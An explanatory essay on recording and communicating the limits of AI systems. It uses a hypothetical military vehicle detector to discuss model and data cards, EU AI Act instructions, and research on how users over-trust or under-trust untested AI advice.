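| Contact | The test team. This statement expires after 12 months. |

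The interval of 87.1 to 92.3% allows only for chance variation among vehicles like those in the test. It does not allow for snow or a new region, so next month's results could fall outside it. It also does not apply in the town behind the front, where only about 42% of alerts would be correct even if the error rates were the same. A record could include the 42% figure, but it should be labelled as a calculation because nobody has measured the detector there.

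Analysts cannot directly see what share of the traffic is military, so the specimen includes a trigger based on alerts, which they can count. The detector flagged 500 of 2,500 vehicles in the test, or one in five, but would flag about one in 24 in the town. If it flags one in ten and its error rates have not changed, about 9% of the traffic is military and about 77% of alerts are correct. A fall in alerts could also mean that the detector has started to miss vehicles, which is an even stronger reason to test it again.

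### What operators must do outside the tested conditions

An analyst who sees snow on the road must not treat the detector's output as evidence of what a vehicle is. If the detector flags a truck, the analyst has to identify it from another source, such as a sharper image or a patrol's report. The analyst also has to search the whole image, because the detector may miss vehicles it would have found on dry ground.

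The commander then decides whether to switch the detector off, restrict its use or ask for a test. If the unit comes under attack at night, the commander might reasonably leave the detector on, since an alert could draw attention to a vehicle that a tired analyst had missed. But this is a new use, so the log should show who allowed it and for how long. Once someone has established what the vehicles were, testers can use the recorded footage to evaluate how well the detector works at night.

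Alerts at dusk need a different rule because the testers have found a specific weakness there. Analysts can keep using these alerts as leads if they have time to check each one. If they don't, a tool that is wrong four times in ten may take up more of their attention than it saves.

### Model cards, data cards and system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards* in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document that states a model's intended use, test results and limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to nutrition labels on food and datasheets for electronic components. A *data card* records where a dataset came from, how people labelled it and what it is meant for. A data card for the detector could show that every training image came from a desert, so an engineer could expect trouble with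 snow before anyone flew over it.

The Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires both in a programme's written test strategy, though the manual's section on data management requires such documents only "as necessary". The test strategy is a planning document that an analyst may never see, so the manual has separate requirements for what reaches users. Testers must evaluate the instructions and resources that users receive, and a programme with useless instructions should fail that part of the evaluation even if its model card is excellent. Testers must also evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected range of performance, and whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

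The *system card* that accompanies a general-purpose model, such as the one for Claude Mythos 5.2, is usually longer and can run to well over a hundred pages. It covers the model and the safeguards around it. Governments and researchers can learn a lot from it about catastrophic risks. But the pharmacy whose model orders repeat prescriptions is unlikely to learn from it how often the model confuses two similar drug names, because the developer did not test the model for that pharmacy. The pharmacy has to write its own statement of limits for its service.

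### What the law requires in instructions and labels

Article 13 of the EU AI Act will require every high-risk system to come with *instructions for use* that are concise, complete, correct, clear and understandable to the organisations that use the system. The provider has to state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The instructions must also describe any changes planned at the first assessment, the human oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs and, where relevant, how to collect its logs.

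This covers most of the specimen. The main omission is an explicit list of untested conditions. A provider who wrote "tested in daylight" would disclose the tested condition but leave readers to work out which conditions were untested. The Act also requires users to take measures to follow the instructions and to monitor the system according to them. A clear limit in the instructions can therefore change who is at fault when something goes wrong. These duties are among the postponed high-risk rules.

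*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) explains that developers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to give documentation to companies that build on their models, and that the Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. Free open-source models are exempt from much of this unless they pose a systemic risk.

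Labelling for American medical devices has a longer history. A prescription device's labelling must give clinicians the information they need to use the device safely, including its purpose, relevant hazards and precautions. Misleading labelling makes the device misbranded, so the company has a legal reason to make the labelling accurate. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance recommending that the labelling of AI-enabled devices describe the model's performance and known limitations, which could be done in a model card.

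| Record | Main readers | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Engineers, testers and buyers | What an operator should do |
| Data card | Engineers and testers | How the finished system performs |
| System card | The public, researchers and governments | Results for one customer's task |
| Article 13 instructions | Organisations that use the system | An explicit list of untested conditions |
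| US device labelling | Clinicians | Results at a particular hospital |

### How the information gets lost

The detector's test results pass through several people before they reach an analyst. The developer sends them to an *integrator*, the company that builds the detector into the drone's software. The integrator briefs the commander, who briefs the unit.

| Recipient | What the recipient sees or hears |
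|---|---|
| Integrator | 450 of 500 alerts correct in daylight over desert, with 20% military traffic; night untested |
| Commander | "90% accurate in desert trials" |
| Analyst, at the briefing | "Tested and approved" |
| Analyst, on the screen | "Military vehicle: 94%" |

Almost all the useful information has been lost in this hypothetical chain, although nobody has lied. The integrator's summary uses "accuracy" to mean the share of alerts that are correct. The 94% on the screen is the model's confidence in one image, but the analyst may mistake it for the model's success rate in tests. A better summary would give the limits with the number, as in "nine in ten alerts correct, in daylight, over desert, near the front".

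Secrecy can also keep the limits from reaching users. An enemy who learned that nobody had tested the detector against decoys would have a good reason to build some, so the army may classify the record above the analysts' clearance. It can still give them an instruction without explaining it, such as "confirm every stationary vehicle from a second source". People follow a rule more reluctantly when they don't know the reason for it, so each shift should include a cleared supervisor who has read the full record.

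If the developer treats the training data as a commercial secret, the integrator may be unable to tell whether a new infrared camera produces images like those the model was trained on. The developer could at least state which cameras the data came from without sharing the images. As with access to logs, the customer has to secure this information in the contract.

When staff leave, the unit can lose what they learned but never wrote down, such as an experienced analyst's knowledge that the detector performs poorly on buses with roof racks. Even if the unit keeps notes, the next analyst may not find them if they are stored separately from the software, just as the remarks about the Minab site reportedly never reached the targeting database. Linking the record to the software version would help, because analysts could open it from the screen they already use, and someone would have to check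 after each update whether each statement still applied.

### Do developers write the limits down?

Liang and colleagues studied the 74,970 models that Hugging Face hosted in October 2022 and found model cards for 32,111 of them. Only 17.4% of the cards had a section on limitations, while 74.3% had one on training. About 7% of all the models therefore had a limitations section. The researchers searched for sections by keyword, so they probably missed some limitations listed under other headings.

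Popular models had better cards, but only 39% of the 100 most downloaded models with a card had a limitations section. Of those sections, 89.2% included a disclaimer, such as a statement that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool. Such a disclaimer helps protect the company legally, but it would be more useful to doctors if it also listed the kinds of patients for whom the model makes errors.

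Cards have become more common since then. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found one for 66.4% of about three million models in September 2026, although they checked only that the file existed. The contents seem to have improved less. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that roughly 60% described out-of-scope uses. Many mentioned limitations, but few described them in depth. Dataset cards are worse still, according to an analysis by Kapitsaki that Mojica-Hanke and colleagues cite. Only 6.81% of 11,682 cards for popular datasets had a section on bias and limitations.

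Writing a card takes too little time to explain these gaps. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took an average of 40 minutes to write. Finding out what a model's limits are is harder. Someone who never tested a model at night can't report how well it works then, but they can write "not tested at night" in a few seconds.

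After researchers added model cards to some models, weekly downloads of those models rose moderately compared with similar models, apparently because people noticed the cards or because the platform made the models easier to find. But downloads measure use, and a card could increase use without making anyone more careful. The figures also come mostly from public models. A defence contractor, for example, may document its products much better or much worse, and outsiders cannot check.

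Even a complete card can be hard to use. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) concludes that, without careful design, such cards are inaccessible to many people who use models at work. But participants valued them for tracing how an organisation had reached a decision, which is a good reason to keep the full card for commanders and investigators and give analysts the one-page version.

### Do people rely less on an AI when they learn it is untested?

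Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested almost exactly this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from an adviser, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers told them either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that it was still being tested and trained.

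Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the description of extensive testing raised that rate by only about 1.7 percentage points. People who already trusted AI more than average responded more strongly to the description, while the others mostly followed their existing opinion. The statement had some effect, but a unit could not rely on it alone to stop analysts from using an untested detector.

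The researchers also chose at random whether each recommendation was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. Some participants therefore trusted it more without good reason. A real test result should be more informative than that label, but an analyst who hears that a detector was "extensively tested" and then uses it in snow has about as little reason for extra trust if the tests didn't cover snow.

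Future officers may respond more sensibly to information about testing. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%). The description made almost no difference (11.7% against 11.4%) in a comparison group of 702 university-educated young people from the earlier survey.

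The cadets were also less likely to follow the AI when its advice was wrong. They did so an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Military education may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish that, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point and the comparison group took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets and before most people had used a chatbot.

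Cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. They kept a different answer or declined to change in 44.4% of the easier trials with AI advice, compared with 45.1% for the other group. This measure is crude because people can keep an answer out of self-confidence as well as distrust of the AI, but it suggests that warnings have a drawback. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after, by their account, the crew rejected the combat system's correct identification. If a warning makes analysts ignore the detector in the desert in daylight, where nine in ten alerts are right, the unit will lose much of the detector's benefit.

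### Showing users confidence and error rates

A display can change how often people follow an AI's advice without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. With one presentation, participants followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice.

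If overriding wrong advice led to a right answer, participants were right in 0.75 × 67.8% + 0.25 × 43.8% ≈ 62% of cases with the first presentation and about 67% with the second. Both groups would have done better by accepting everything the AI recommended, since it was right in 75% of cases. This doesn't justify accepting all AI advice in targeting, where a wrong identification can kill people and a missed one may only require another look. But the result shows why a test of an interface has to measure how often people follow right advice separately from how often they follow wrong advice.

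More specific information seems to help users more. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) reports studies in three fields, with 225 people. The researchers told participants how a model performed on particular groups of cases. Participants became better at correcting the model's failures and relied on it more where it was accurate. For the detector, this suggests that "often mistakes buses for missile launchers" would be a more useful warning than "may make errors".

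Results for other displays are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. Questions that prompted reflection also helped. Showing the AI's past performance worked less well, and people still tended to follow wrong advice. A good record could lead users to trust the AI in cases unlike the earlier ones. Confidence scores have a related weakness, since a learned model can assign high confidence to an image unlike anything in its training data. A score that works well in daylight therefore needs to be tested separately at night.

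Users' own experience with a system does not reliably make up for a poor record of its limits. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult questions with AI advisers that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to trust a helpful adviser 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right.

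Analysts who never learn what the flagged vehicles were are like the second group. They could use the detector for a year without discovering that it fails on buses. The unit already checks 50 alerts a week to monitor the software, and it could show the analysts those results. The participants in these experiments were mostly ordinary people or students doing unfamiliar tasks for a short time, so the size of any benefit for trained analysts is uncertain.

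### Warnings, training and technical limits

The 2026 paper *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* separates warnings about a context, such as a description of an AI's accuracy for a type of task, from warnings about a particular output, such as disclaimers and highlighted text. The detector could use both. At the start of a shift, analysts could see a notice that nobody has tested the detector in snow, and an individual alert could carry the label "bus or launcher: check second image".

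Warnings have to be rare enough for people to notice them. An analyst learns nothing from "AI can make mistakes" if it appears on every alert, but a label that appears only on possible launchers identifies the few alerts that need more time. The software also has to detect a condition before it can warn anyone about it, which is easy for darkness and very hard for a good decoy.

| Method | Good for | Main weakness |
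|---|---|---|
| Document | Detail that testers, buyers and commanders need | Operators may not read it |
| Warning on the screen | Conditions that software can sense | People ignore frequent warnings |
| Training | Failures that people must recognise themselves | Staff forget or leave |
| Technical limit | Uses that the commander has ruled out | It can block a justified exception |

Training should include examples of the AI failing, which the 2003 Patriot crews' training largely left out. Analysts could practise on recorded cases in which the detector is wrong, and find out after each one whether they caught the error. A short lecture on AI might do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with some, and 16% among those with the most. The groups differed in many other ways,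 so the pattern does not prove that a little education causes overconfidence, but it is a reason to test analysts after a course instead of just recording their attendance.

A limit built into the software doesn't depend on anyone remembering it. The software could stop raising alerts when the image is too dark or when the drone leaves the region where testers tried the detector. It must then display "detector off" prominently, because an analyst who doesn't know about the limit could take the lack of alerts to mean the road is empty. Commanders also need a way to override the limit in an emergency, and the software should record who did so and why. If overrides become routine, the unit is using the detector in a new condition, and the test team should evaluate it under that condition.

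### Do long disclosures just shift the blame?

Critics of disclosure argue that a company can list 200 limitations, sell the product anyway and blame the customer when one of them causes harm. There is some evidence for this. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues found only 1,394 relevant mentions of the AI Act in more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face. Most were short statements about compliance and responsibility, with little detail on how to comply, and some passed the responsibility to users. Palantir's denial of responsibility for Maven's data may be correct under its contract, but it would not have helped an officer with several minutes to review a target.

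The experiments partly support the critics too. A general statement about testing barely changed what the public did. But specific descriptions of an AI's failures improved people's decisions, and the cadets responded to the adviser's test status. Disclosure can work, then, but an army should find out whether a particular statement works before relying on it.

The Department of Defense manual already tells testers to evaluate users' instructions. They could do this with a simple trial in which 20 analysts receive the one-page statement and some recorded footage, part of it from after dark. If 12 of them report a vehicle as military based only on a night alert, the statement has failed, even if it is accurate. The team would then try a clearer instruction or a technical limit and repeat the trial with other analysts.

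Users also cannot act on some of the limitations they are given. "Performance may decline when inputs differ from the training distribution" is accurate, but an analyst cannot see the training distribution. Developers should have to say that snow causes errors if they know it does, or write "not tested in snow" if they don't know. If the analyst cannot recognise the condition at all, as with a convincing decoy, the army has to add another check or accept the risk openly, and the commander who accepts it should sign the record.
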